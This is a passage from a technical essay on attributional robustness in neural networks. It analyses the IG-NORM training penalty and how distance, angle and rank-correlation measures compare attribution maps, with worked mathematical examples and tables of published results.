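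1. The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of w. The IG score of feature i for a change δ is therefore −y w_iδ_i times a factor that all the features share, namely the average slope of φ between the two inputs.
2. The L_1 norm of IG is that slope times Σ|w_iδ_i|.
3. Because φ is convex, the slope is largest when the argument of φ rises as far as possible. Setting δ_i = −yε sign(w_i) achieves this, and it also makes Σ|w_iδ_i| as large as the ball allows.
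4. With this δ, every product −y w_iδ_i equals ε|w_i|. No score is negative, so the norm equals the sum.

Both objectives then reduce to φ(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁), a form of soft-margin training that requires each example to be on the correct side of the boundary and some distance from it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that robust prediction and robust interpretation are equivalent for these one-layer classifiers. That is true of their penalty, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, because the gradient of a one-layer model can't change direction. The model's IG map from a fixed baseline a is a multiple of the vector with entries (x_i − a_i)w_i, so the map's direction changes only as much as the input does, and adversarial training isn't needed to stabilise it.

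### The gap between the penalty and a difference of maps

In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues say they want a model with "similar attributions for all perturbed images around the training image". The direct way to train for this would be to compute the attribution maps of x and x′ from a fixed baseline a and penalise the attribution distance, ‖IG(a, x′) − IG(a, x)‖₁. The formula beside the stated aim in the slides instead penalises the size of IG(x, x′), which does not involve a.

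The penalty vector IG(x, x′) can differ from the change in the attribution map. Let f = x₁x₂ stand in for the loss, with x = (1, 1) and x′ = (1, 1.2). Only the second feature changes, by 0.2, and its partial derivative is x₁ = 1 along the whole path, so the penalty vector is (0, 0.2). From the baseline (0, 0), IG splits the product equally between the two features, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for x and (0.6, 0.6) for x′. The difference between these maps is (0.1, 0.1).

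Both vectors have an L_1 norm of 0.2, but they assign the change to different features. The direction of the map does not change, so a heat map that shows each score as a share of the total looks the same before and after, yet the IG-NORM penalty is 0.2.

The penalty can also differ in size from the attribution distance. For x′ = (1.2, 0.833), the product is still 1 and both zero-baseline maps are (0.5, 0.5), so the attribution distance is zero. But IG(x, x′) is (0.183, −0.183), which gives an L_1 penalty of 0.367, higher than for the previous move.

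For two features, by Green's theorem, each entry of IG(x, x′) differs from the corresponding entry of IG(a, x′) − IG(a, x) by the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the triangle with corners a, x and x′. The difference has opposite signs for the two features, so both vectors have the same sum. In the first move, the triangle has an area of 0.1 and the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the entries differ by 0.1. With more features, every pair contributes such a term. The mixed derivatives of additive functions are zero, so for these functions the penalty vector equals the difference between the two maps.

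Neural networks aren't additive, so their mixed derivatives can shift attribution from one pixel to another. IG-NORM doesn't limit these derivatives over most of the triangle formed by x, x′ and the baseline. It depends only on the loss inside the input ball, which contains the triangle's short side, from x to x′, but not most of the region that extends back to the baseline.

Several later papers overlook this. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, set IG(x, x′) equal to the difference between two maps from a black baseline, and credit Chen and colleagues with a similar definition. Their equation is correct for the sum of the entries but generally not for each entry. Wang and Kong describe the 2019 method as minimising ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖_p, where x̃ is the altered image and g is IG from a black image unless they state otherwise. They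 use this description to criticise norm-based defences for ignoring the angle between attributions. The L_1 penalty does ignore angles, but it isn't a distance between the maps Wang and Kong define.

In *FAR*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020) correctly derive IG-NORM from a general penalty on the difference between two maps by choosing x itself as the baseline. The map of x is then IG(x, x), which is the zero vector, so only IG(x, x′) remains. The penalty can therefore be called a difference of maps, but the baseline changes with every training image and one of the two maps is always blank, so nobody would show such maps to a pathologist.

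### What a penalty of zero would guarantee

If training succeeded completely, the IG-NORM penalty at x would be zero. The penalty is zero exactly when the loss is constant in the ball. If it is zero, every entry of IG(x, x′) is zero for every x′ in the ball. By completeness, the entries sum to ℓ_y(x′) − ℓ_y(x), so ℓ_y(x′) = ℓ_y(x). Conversely, if the loss is constant in the ball, its gradient there is zero, and so is IG.

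The loss gradient is stable here only in the sense that it is zero throughout the interior of the ball. It therefore has no direction, and any cosine with it is undefined. The attribution map is blank, so it doesn't show which pixels mattered.

IG from a distant baseline isn't blank, but it can still change. Consider the loss

$$\ell_y(x_1,x_2) = \max\big(0,\; 0.5-\max(x_1,x_2)\big)$$

The loss starts at 0.5 for the black image (0, 0) and falls to zero once either feature reaches 0.5. Let x = (1, 0.99) and x′ = (0.99, 1), with a budget of 0.1 per feature. The loss is zero everywhere in the ball, so the penalty is zero. On the line from (0, 0) to x, the first feature is always slightly larger, so it alone lowers the loss and IG is (−0.5, 0). On the line to x′, the second feature alone lowers the loss, and IG is (0, −0.5). Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore moves all the attribution to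 the other feature and turns the map by 90 degrees. The two lines run on opposite sides of a ridge at x₁ = x₂, and the loss changes along them only between the baseline and the point where it reaches zero, well outside the ball.

Many heat maps explain the logit f_y rather than the loss, which leaves a further gap in the guarantee. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit therefore leaves the loss, the penalty and the predicted class unchanged for every image, but it adds the attribution of c to the map of f_y. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, though nothing in training particularly favours such a term.

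Confidence matters more in practice. For two classes, let M(x) be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), and its gradient is −∇M/(1 + e^M). Multiply both logits by 5, for an image with M = 2. M rises to 10, and the loss gradient becomes about 500 times shorter. If the network classifies the whole ball correctly with a similar margin, the penalty falls by a factor of roughly that order. But the scaling has only multiplied each logit's IG map by 5, so the angle between any two maps is the same as before. (Where part of the ball is misclassified, the same scaling raises the loss and can raise the penalty.)

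### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues compared the trained networks' ordinary IG maps before and after an attack. The penalty doesn't directly measure changes in these maps, so the experiments show whether lowering it also reduces those changes. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower. They ran the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues three times on each correctly classified test image, because results on graphics processors varied slightly between runs, and kept the result with the lowest Kendall's τ.

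In this table, k is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets. "Attacked accuracy" is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under a separate attack on the label.

| Dataset | Measure | Natural training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-k intersection | 46.6% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| | Kendall's τ | 0.176 | 0.242 | 0.284 | 0.311 |
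| | Attacked accuracy | 0.0% | 92.5% | 81.4% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k intersection | 39.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| | Kendall's τ | 0.461 | 0.625 | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| | Attacked accuracy | 0.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| GTSRB | Top-k intersection | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| | Kendall's τ | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.768 |
| | Attacked accuracy | 21.1% | 83.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
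| Flower | Top-k intersection | 8.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.3% |
| | Kendall's τ | 0.498 | 0.778 | 0.759 | 0.797 |
| | Attacked accuracy | 0.0% | 41.9% | 24.3% | 47.1% |

Both objectives beat natural training on every measure here, often by a wide margin. For the windflower photograph, the naturally trained network kept only one of the top 1,000 pixels, while the network trained with IG-NORM kept 588 and the one trained with IG-SUM-NORM kept 601.

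The improvement over adversarial training is less consistent. IG-SUM-NORM has higher top-k intersection and τ on all four datasets. IG-NORM also has higher top-k intersection on all four, but adversarial training has higher τ on Fashion-MNIST (0.625 against 0.617) and Flower (0.778 against 0.759), and their τ values on GTSRB differ by less than 0.004. Chen et al. nevertheless write that their models are consistently better than adversarially trained ones in attribution robustness. The Flower comparison also uses few images. The test set has 136, and each network classified between 112 and 118 of them correctly.

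On Flower, most of the improvement over natural training comes from adversarial training alone, which raises the top-1,000 intersection by 48 percentage points, while IG-SUM-NORM adds another 10. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training adds only 7 points and IG-SUM-NORM adds a further 26. On GTSRB, any defence had less room to improve on natural training, because the attack was not very effective on such small images at a budget of 8/255.

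With plain gradients in place of IG, IG-SUM-NORM again did better than adversarial training on three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, where its lead with IG had been largest, it did slightly worse, with a top-100 intersection of 54.9% against 58.4% and a τ of 0.367 against 0.395. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal and call for more investigation.

Chen et al. describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as very small, which is true on MNIST, where IG-NORM lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, IG-NORM lowered it from 90.9% to 85.1%, so the network made over 60% more errors, although adversarial training lowered accuracy by nearly as much.

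One NeurIPS reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper objected that measures such as Kendall's τ were bound to improve given the constraints imposed in training. That would be fair if the penalty were a distance between maps, but it isn't, and the two rows where IG-NORM has a lower τ than adversarial training also suggest that the improvement was not automatic. The same reviewer was more convincing in arguing that the method fixes a measurable form of brittleness but leaves open the harder question of correct attribution. Another reviewer asked whether people would notice a gain of 0.02 in such a measure.

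### Trouble with the optimisation

The penalty never came close to zero. Chen and colleagues report that when IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1 while ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ was still between 10 and 20. Since λ was 1, the penalty made up more than nine tenths of the objective. Elsewhere they put the remaining penalty at tens to hundreds. The networks in the table were therefore still far from the flat loss that a zero penalty requires, so their results don't show how the maps of a fully optimised network would behave.

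Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, and training did become very unstable as they added layers. Or the architecture may be inherently unsuited to robust attributions. A reviewer asked whether "architecture" meant these particular networks or neural networks in general, which matters a good deal for whether a better optimiser would help.

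If λ was too large, training did not converge, and if it was too small, the attributions were not robust. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for each dataset and kept the value that gave the most robust attributions.

Their own check on the number of points m is perhaps the most telling sign of instability. They trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten values of m in the gradient step, from 10 to 100, and adopted 50 because it gave the best attribution robustness:

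| Training on MNIST | Top-100 intersection | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, m = 10 | 67.1% | 0.257 |
| IG-NORM, m = 50 | 71.4% | 0.284 |
| IG-NORM, m = 60 | 63.6% | 0.223 |
| IG-NORM, m = 100 | 59.7% | 0.221 |
| Adversarial training | 62.6% | 0.242 |

Of the ten settings, m = 100 did worst on both measures, and worse than adversarial training. This is unexpected, because more points give a better approximation of IG and so should do at least as well as m = 50. Eight of the ten settings beat adversarial training on both measures, so the advantage is probably real, but the 71.4% in the main results is the best of ten runs.

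Wang and colleagues had similar difficulties when they trained IG-NORM on CIFAR-10 with the released code. They found it sensitive to the initial weights and much slower to converge than the other methods they tried. It gave the most robust attributions of those methods, but it took a long time to train and lost a lot of accuracy.

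## Why a small distance between attributions allows a large angle

Suppose a defender avoids the trouble with IG-NORM by penalising a true attribution distance, ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖_p, with both maps computed from the same fixed baseline. Wang and Kong argue that this would still be the wrong thing to minimise. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers judge whether an attribution is robust by whether its features keep their order, usually with Kendall's τ.
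2. The order of the features follows the direction of the attribution, so a smaller angle tends to mean a higher τ.
3. An L_p distance between two attributions does not fix the angle between them.
4. A defence should therefore minimise the angle instead of the L_p distance.

The opening claim is nearly right as a description of practice. Wang and Kong write that all earlier studies of attribution robustness use τ as a key measure, although Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's correlation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists top-k intersection, τ and Spearman's correlation as the usual choices, and repeats a complaint that they can penalise changes unfairly. The link between order and direction depends on a theorem about the expected value of τ, which needs its own assumptions, whereas the link between distance and angle follows from geometry and can be calculated exactly.

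### Maps at equal distances

Wang and Kong open with a figure showing the IG map of one image and three altered versions of that map. All three have an L_1 distance of 0.7 from the original map, but Wang and Kong describe their τ values as "drastically different". The cosine similarities change along with τ. This single example shows that such differences can occur, but not how often. The caption also omits the length of the original map, so readers cannot tell whether 0.7 is large or small.

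Two features are enough to reproduce the effect. The attributions (1.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.433) are both at an L_2 distance of 0.5 from the original attribution (1, 0), so a penalty on that distance is the same for both. However, (1.5, 0) points in the same direction as the original, while (0.75, 0.433) is rotated by 30 degrees.

L_p distance can also misrank two altered maps by how well they keep the original's top features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples with gradient maps. For a table of data, the altered map closer to the original in L_p distance kept 67% of the top three features, while the farther one kept all of them. For an image, the closer map kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the farther one kept 92%. According to the paper, this happens because the norm treats all features equally, whereas a reader looks mostly at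 the few with the highest scores. These examples were also hand-picked, but they compare distance with feature overlap directly, so they don't depend on any link between order and angle.

### The largest angle that a distance allows

Let g be the original attribution, with L_2 length ‖g‖, and suppose the altered attribution g′ lies within an L_2 distance r of it. The possible positions of g′ fill a ball of radius r around the tip of g. The largest possible angle between g and g′ is the farthest a line from the origin can turn away from g and still hit this ball.

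Take a line that leaves the origin at an angle α to g, with α below 90 degrees. The shortest distance from the tip of g to this line is ‖g‖ sin α, by the right-angled triangle that has g as its longest side. The line reaches the ball only if that distance is at most r. If α is 90 degrees or more, the closest point on the line is the origin itself, at a distance of ‖g‖, so the line misses the ball whenever r < ‖g‖. Together these two cases give

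$$\alpha_{\max} = \arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{\|g\|_2}\right) \qquad\text{if } r<\|g\|_2$$

The line at the largest angle to g is tangent to the ball. At the point of tangency, g′ has length √(‖g‖² − r²), so the map at this angle is also somewhat shorter than the original.

If r is greater than ‖g‖, the ball contains the origin and therefore some points in every direction, so any angle up to 180 degrees is possible. (If r equals ‖g‖ exactly, the angle can come as close to 90 degrees as one likes without reaching it.)

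The table keeps r at 0.5 and varies only the length of g. The last column gives the angle when the change g′ − g is perpendicular to g.

| Length of g | r / ‖g‖ | Largest possible angle | Angle for a change at right angles to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30° | 27° |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 56° | 40° |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 180° | 51° |

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. A random change to a map would therefore rotate it by about the angle in the right-angle column, which for longer maps is nearly the worst case. But an attacker chooses the change, so the worst case is the safer guide.

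The attribution (0.4, 0) can become (0, 0.3), which is exactly 0.5 away. This change turns the map by 90 degrees and moves all the credit from one feature to the other. The attribution can also become (−0.1, 0), which points the opposite way. Heat maps that show absolute values reduce the problem slightly, because two vectors without negative entries can be at most 90 degrees apart. The arcsine limit still applies to these maps, because taking absolute values preserves each vector's length and never increases the distance between vectors.

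A small change can rotate a short attribution vector by a large angle, just as it can a short gradient. An absolute threshold on distance can therefore miss large changes in short attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mismatch in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. SHAP scores each feature by its average effect when it joins subsets of the other features, and estimates that average by sampling. They reran SHAP with different samples on the same trained model and the same input. In their example of a refused loan, two runs had none of their top three features in common. Across several datasets, they found that L_2 distance can understate such changes, while rank-based measures reveal them.

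The reference scale for L_2 distance comes from random maps whose scores add up to 0.4, a total that is the same for every input. If the absolute scores in each of two maps add up to only 0.05, the maps are at most 0.1 apart, even if they share no important feature. Maps with such small totals may account for part of the understatement, but differences between features with nearly equal scores can also produce it.

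L_2 distance can also overstate a change. Doubling every score in g moves the map by ‖g‖ without changing its angle. For the attribution (4, 3, 2, 1), doubling moves the map by 5.48, almost four times the 1.41 from swapping the top two scores, but it leaves the order of the features and every top-k set unchanged.

A network can therefore reduce a distance penalty simply by shrinking its logits. Dividing them all by 10 cuts every attribution distance tenfold and, like the earlier rescaling, leaves the angles unchanged. The classification loss limits how far training shrinks the maps, because it favors confident correct predictions. But a fall in attribution distance during training doesn't by itself show that the maps' directions have become more stable.

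### Distances relative to length

The arcsine formula also supports the strongest objection to Wang and Kong's conclusion. The distance r enters it only through the ratio r/‖g‖. Suppose a defence guarantees that

$$\frac{\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}\le\rho<1$$

The angle is then at most arcsin ρ, whatever the length of the map. A relative distance of 0.1 allows an angle of up to 5.7 degrees, and a relative distance of 0.5 allows up to 30 degrees. An L_2 bound can therefore limit the change in direction if it is relative to the length of the map. The problem that Wang and Kong identify comes from using absolute distances, which are not scaled by that length.

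*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) uses the same fact to convert a Euclidean bound T on the attribution change into a bound on the cosine distance, 1 − cos α, provided T is at most ‖g(x)‖₂. By the geometry above, cos α is then at least √(1 − T²/‖g(x)‖₂²).

A second way to take account of length is to divide each map by its own length before measuring the distance. Write û and v̂ for two maps scaled to length 1, at an angle α to each other. Then

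$$\|\hat u-\hat v\|_2^2 = 1+1-2\cos\alpha = 4\sin^2(\alpha/2)$$

so the distance between them is 2 sin(α/2). It grows steadily from 0 for maps that point the same way to 2 for maps that point in opposite directions. A distance of 0.5 now always means 29 degrees, a distance of 1 means 60 degrees, and √2 means a right angle. For the earlier pair, (1.5, 0) is at a normalised distance of 0 from (1, 0), while (0.75, 0.433) is at 0.52.

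Wang and Kong's training method penalises 1 − cos α. By the same equation, that penalty is half the squared L_2 distance between the two maps after each is scaled to unit length. Their alternative to an L_p distance is therefore an L_2 distance between normalised maps. This considerably narrows the case against norms, though the method is no less useful.

The relative distance includes changes in a map's length, which the normalised distance excludes. Doubling a map gives a relative distance of 1 and a normalised distance of 0. The doubling matters to someone who reads the scores as amounts, such as the number of points that income added to a credit score. With IG, though, completeness means that the change in output from the baseline has also doubled, so the doubling is already visible in the output.

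Several recent evaluations compare maps by direction or rescale them first. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* measures changes in direction on the grounds that people usually normalise maps before displaying them. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, propose a variant of IG with a different path and test its stability with a measure called Max Sensitivity. They add random noise of up to 0.02 to every input value, compute the new map, and divide both maps by their L_2 lengths. The score is the distance between the two rescaled maps divided by the length of the noise, and they keep the largest of ten tries. Two unit-length maps separated by an angle α are 2 sin(α/2) apart, so for a given noise length the score depends only on the angle. On 64 images for each of six networks, ordinary IG had the lower (more stable) median score on four networks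 and their method on two.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) measures the percentage change in each feature's score, because different attribution methods produce scores of very different sizes. Bounding this change also limits the angle. If no score changes by more than a fraction ρ of itself, the whole map moves by at most ρ times its length, so the arcsine bound applies. But this measure is strict about unimportant features. A move from (1, 0.001) to (1, 0.002) changes the second score by 100% but turns the map by less than a tenth of a degree.

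Some normalisations change a map's direction. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The maps (13, 12, 11) and (11, 12, 13) are only 8 degrees apart. After min-max scaling they become (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), which are 78 degrees apart and would look like opposites. In most real heat maps the smallest absolute score is probably close to zero, so min-max scaling does little more than divide by the largest score, which preserves direction.

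Absolute distances are still in use. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, defines Max Sensitivity as the largest norm of the difference between two maps, without normalising it. Dividing all of a method's attributions by 10 would therefore make its result ten times better. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) allows a choice of distance and notes that L_2 captures absolute drift while cosine distance emphasises relative importance. It converts the average drift Δ into a stability score, 1/(1 + Δ), which it calls scale-consistent whichever distance is used. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but with L_2 it still depends on the scale of the attributions. If the L_2 drift is 1, the score is 0.5, and dividing every attribution by 10 raises it to 0.91 without changing the features' relative importance.

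### The effect of the number of features

The arcsine formula uses the L_2 norm for both the distance and the length. Wang and Kong's figure fixes the L_1 distance instead, and the angle then also depends on the number of features.

For any change e in a map with d features,

$$\frac{\|e\|_1}{\sqrt d}\le\|e\|_2\le\|e\|_1$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when the change is spread evenly over all features, and the right one when it falls on a single feature. The L_2 distance, which determines the angle, can therefore vary widely for the same L_1 distance. In a 224 × 224 colour image, where √d is 388, an L_1 distance of 0.7 can correspond to an L_2 distance of anything from 0.0018 to 0.7.

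An L_1 bound also limits the L_2 distance, which is never larger than the L_1 distance. But the L_2 length of the map may be much smaller than its L_1 norm. Suppose the absolute scores of a map add up to 1. Its L_2 length is 1 if one feature has the entire score, but only 1/√d if all d features share it equally. In the second case, a change that is small compared with the total of 1 can be several times the L_2 length of the map.

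For example, adding 1% of the total to a single feature of an evenly spread map lengthens the map along its original direction from 1/√d to 1.01/√d. It also adds a perpendicular component of length 0.01√(1 − 1/d). The tangent of the angle between the original and changed maps is the perpendicular length divided by the new length along the original direction, which is 0.01√(d − 1)/1.01.

| Input | Features d | Angle after a 1% change in L_1 |
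|---|---|---|
| Four-feature example | 4 | 1.0° |
| MNIST image | 784 | 15° |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 29° |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 75° |

Even a relative L_1 distance, which corrects for the size of the map, barely limits the angle when the map is spread over many features. The general inequalities guarantee an angle below 90 degrees only if the relative L_1 distance is less than 1/√d, or about 0.26% for the colour image. Real maps concentrate their credit on fewer pixels. If only k features share the credit, the threshold rises to 1/√k.

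L_∞ bounds are weaker still, since a small change in every feature can add up to a large L_2 distance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) scales each map to unit norm to compare methods, then records the largest L_∞ difference over 50 noisy copies of an image. If unit norm means an L_2 length of 1, this measure stays small when changes are spread over a large image. For example, two maps that each divide their credit equally among a different half of an image's 150,528 values share no important features and are at right angles, but their L_∞ distance is only 0.0036. Normalising the maps lets a distance bound limit the angle only if the distance is L_2, or if the bound is tight enough to make up for the factor of √d.

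### Whether a longer attribution means a safer prediction

Since a longer map is harder to turn by a fixed distance, it would be convenient if length were a good thing in general. Wang and Kong claim something close to this. They assume that the baseline output is zero, so that by completeness the IG scores add up to f_y(x). If no score is negative, then

$$\|g(x)\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i g(x)_i^2}\;\le\;\sum_i g(x)_i=f_y(x)$$

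because squaring the sum gives all the squares plus products that can't be negative. The output is therefore at least as large as the length of the map. Wang and Kong infer that a longer attribution implies higher classification accuracy, and that enlarging it protects the label while reducing the angle protects the explanation.

The inequality is correct, but the inference from it is weak. When no score is negative, the length can lie anywhere between f_y(x)/√d and f_y(x). For a logit of 10 on the colour image, the length can be anything from 0.026 to 10, depending on how concentrated the scores are. A longer attribution can also have a smaller output. The attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has length 1 and an output of 2, while (1.2, 0, 0, 0) has length 1.2 and an output of 1.2.

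The label's safety depends on how far its logit leads the others and how quickly a change to the input can reduce that lead, so a large logit doesn't make a prediction safe either. A network with logits of 10 and 9.9 is close to changing its prediction and has a much smaller lead than one with logits of 3 and −3. Scaling up all the logits lengthens every attribution but doesn't change accuracy or resistance to attacks on the label.

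The argument also requires the raw scores to be non-negative, which IG doesn't guarantee. In the sine example that mixed two features, the IG attribution was (3, −1), with a length of 3.16 and an output of 2, so the inequality fails. Wang and Kong note in their appendix that people take absolute values in practice, which removes the negative scores. But (3, 1) adds up to 4, not 2, so completeness no longer holds and the output can't be inferred from the sum.

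Wang and Kong have a stronger case when they point out that a small angle does not protect the label. A model may also reach its most robust attributions only after its accuracy has fallen to chance, which is why *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports accuracy alongside attribution robustness.

Part of the link between output and length holds even when some scores are negative. Let F be the change in output from the baseline. Since the scores add up to F, the L_2 length of the map is at least |F|/√d, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An absolute distance r smaller than this limits the angle to at most arcsin(r√d/|F|). For the colour image and an output change of 10, the bound rules out some angles only if r is below 0.026.

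## What direction does and does not say about feature rankings

Wang and Kong prefer angles to distances because, they argue, a smaller angle tends to mean a higher τ. If that link is weak, a defence could keep an attribution's direction nearly constant and still leave its ranking open to attack. They support the link with a theorem about averages and a simulation, but neither shows that a given attribution map keeps its ranking when the angle is small.

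### The theorem on angle and order

The theorem compares two altered attributions, X and X′, with the same original attribution Y, under these conditions:

- X and X′ have no negative scores, and Y is a random vector with positive scores.
- A chain of vectors leads from X to X′. Each step either exchanges two entries or multiplies a single entry by a number α, with 0 < α ≤ 1.
- No step in the chain raises the cosine with Y.

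The conclusion is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

where the average runs over the originals Y that meet the last condition. So if swaps and shrinkings lead from X to X′ without ever bringing the vector closer to the direction of Y, then on average X ranks the features at least as much like Y as X′ does.

The usual maps of absolute values meet the condition on signs, but the chain is harder to check because finding one is a combinatorial search. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found a chain at least 80% of the time. They point out that the number of possible chains grows rapidly with the number of features, but a 224 × 224 map has 50,176 pixels, far more than ten. Cosine and τ rise together in their other simulation, which compares one fixed vector of 10,000 entries with 1,000 random ones. However, random vectors may behave differently from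 the maps that an attack produces.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single swap. We number the features so that the entries of X are in descending order, then exchange the entries at positions p and q, where p < q.

1. The swap keeps the length of X, so the cosine falls only if the dot product with Y falls. This happens exactly when (x_p − x_q)(y_p − y_q) > 0. Since x_p > x_q, it follows that y_p > y_q, so Y ranks these two features in the same order as X did.
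2. The pair (p, q) therefore goes from agreement to disagreement, which lowers the sum of signs in τ by 2.
3. The only other pairs that can change involve a feature i ranked between p and q. For each such feature, the sum falls by a further 2[sign(y_p − y_i) + sign(y_i − y_q)].
4. Since y_p > y_q, the score y_i can't be both above y_p and below y_q. The bracket is therefore never negative.

So τ falls by at least 4/(d(d − 1)). Wang and Kong take an average in the last step, but this is unnecessary for a swap because the result holds for every Y that meets the condition. In the earlier four-feature example, swapping the top two scores lowers τ by 4/12, from 1 to 0.667.

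Shrinking is different because it changes the length of the vector. Suppose the original map is (0.9, 1) and an altered map is (2, 1), which reverses the order of the two features. The cosine is 0.93 and τ is −1. Shrinking the first entry from 2 to 0.2 lowers the cosine to 0.86, but it restores the correct order and raises τ to 1. This step meets every condition of the theorem, yet it improves the ranking while increasing the angle to the original map.

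The proof handles such cases by averaging. For this to work, the shrunken feature must outscore the one it drops below in at least half of the originals. That holds if all the scores come from the same distribution, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. Wang and Kong also say that induction trivially extends the result from one step to a long chain. This is less obvious with shrinkings, because Y must satisfy the conditions of all the steps at once.

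For a defender, the theorem's biggest limitation is that its result is an average. The theorem fixes the altered maps and averages over original maps, but in an attack the original is given and the attacker chooses the altered map. The attacker can therefore search for the exceptions that an average allows.

### Reversed rankings at a tiny angle

These exceptions can be extreme. Take two attributions with one dominant feature:

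$$u = (10,\; 0.01,\; 0.02,\; 0.03,\; 0.04), \qquad v = (10,\; 0.04,\; 0.03,\; 0.02,\; 0.01)$$

The two attribution vectors have a cosine of 100.002/100.003, or about 0.99999, so they are about a quarter of a degree apart. Both rank the four pairs that include the first feature in the same order and the other six in opposite orders, which gives Kendall's τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. If there are d features, and the same one dominates both vectors while the rest are in reverse order, τ is (4 − d)/d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, τ is about −0.995, even though the cosine can be arbitrarily close to 1.

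Rankings can also differ sharply at a small angle when no feature dominates, if the scores are nearly equal. The earlier maps (13, 12, 11) and (11, 12, 13) are 8 degrees apart, but the ranking reverses (τ = −1), so even the top feature changes.

A small angle does guarantee something, but only for features whose scores clearly differ. Suppose u and v are at an angle α below 90 degrees, and scale v so that it comes as close to u as possible. The remaining difference has length ‖u‖ sin α, and it can change the gap between two scores by at most √2 times that length. Features i and j therefore keep their order if

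$$\frac{u_i-u_j}{\|u\|_2} > \sqrt2\,\sin\alpha$$

In the five-feature example, the top feature stays first at any angle below about 45 degrees. Two of the minor features, whose scores differ by 0.01, are guaranteed to keep their order only below 0.04 degrees. Limiting the angle therefore protects rankings well where the gaps between scores are large but hardly at all where they are small, which leaves the question of whether the small gaps matter.

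### Whether the order of minor features matters

A person looking at heat maps of u and v would see the same explanation. Kendall's τ distinguishes them because it gives every pair of features equal weight, and in a large map nearly all pairs consist of two minor features. In a map with one score for each of 224 × 224 pixels, 96% of the pairs include none of the top 1,000 pixels. A low τ can therefore come almost entirely from pixels that nobody would notice.

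Ties also distort τ. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero. If 80% of an image is black, about 64% of its pixel pairs are tied. A tied pair adds nothing in the formula Wang and Kong use for τ, so τ can't exceed 0.36 even when the map hasn't changed. This may partly explain why τ on MNIST stayed between 0.176 and 0.311 in the experiments with IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, although some versions of τ correct for ties.

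The tail can sometimes matter. If each of the top 1,000 pixels scores 10 and each of the other 49,176 scores 1, the minor pixels hold over 80% of the total credit. An attack that moves this credit from one side of the image to the other changes the explanation substantially, but a measure restricted to the top 1,000 pixels would miss it. Even then, the change matters because of where the credit lies, not because of the exact order of the minor pixels.

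Several researchers have concluded that robustness should concern only the top features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) defines k-stability, a measure of how reliably the top of a ranking can be told apart, and leaves out the lower-ranked features because the top ones are likely to be more relevant. Chao Chen and colleagues (not the group behind IG-NORM) argue that people can attend to only a few features, so an explanation is stable if those few stay on top.

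The two hand-picked examples described earlier illustrate the point, but the caption in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* gives both altered maps the same symbol, which makes it hard to tell which is which. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a workshop version of the work, supply the distances that settle it:

| Example | Altered map | L_2 distance from the original | Top features kept |
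|---|---|---|---|
| Table of data | closer | 1.1 | 67% of the top 3 |
| Table of data | farther | 2.4 | 100% of the top 3 |
| Image | closer | 0.07 | 36% of the top 50 |
| Image | farther | 0.10 | 92% of the top 50 |

Chen and colleagues extend the criticism of L_p norms to every measure that uses all the features, including cosine similarity. For example, if half of the features score 1.1 and the other half score 1, swapping the two groups' scores changes the attribution map's direction by only 5.5 degrees but replaces every feature in the top half.

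### Score gaps and ranking thickness

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose starts from the score gap between two features,

$$h(x,i,j) = g(x)_i - g(x)_j$$

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's probability. If feature i is in the top k and feature j is not, the attacker wants an input at which this gap is negative.

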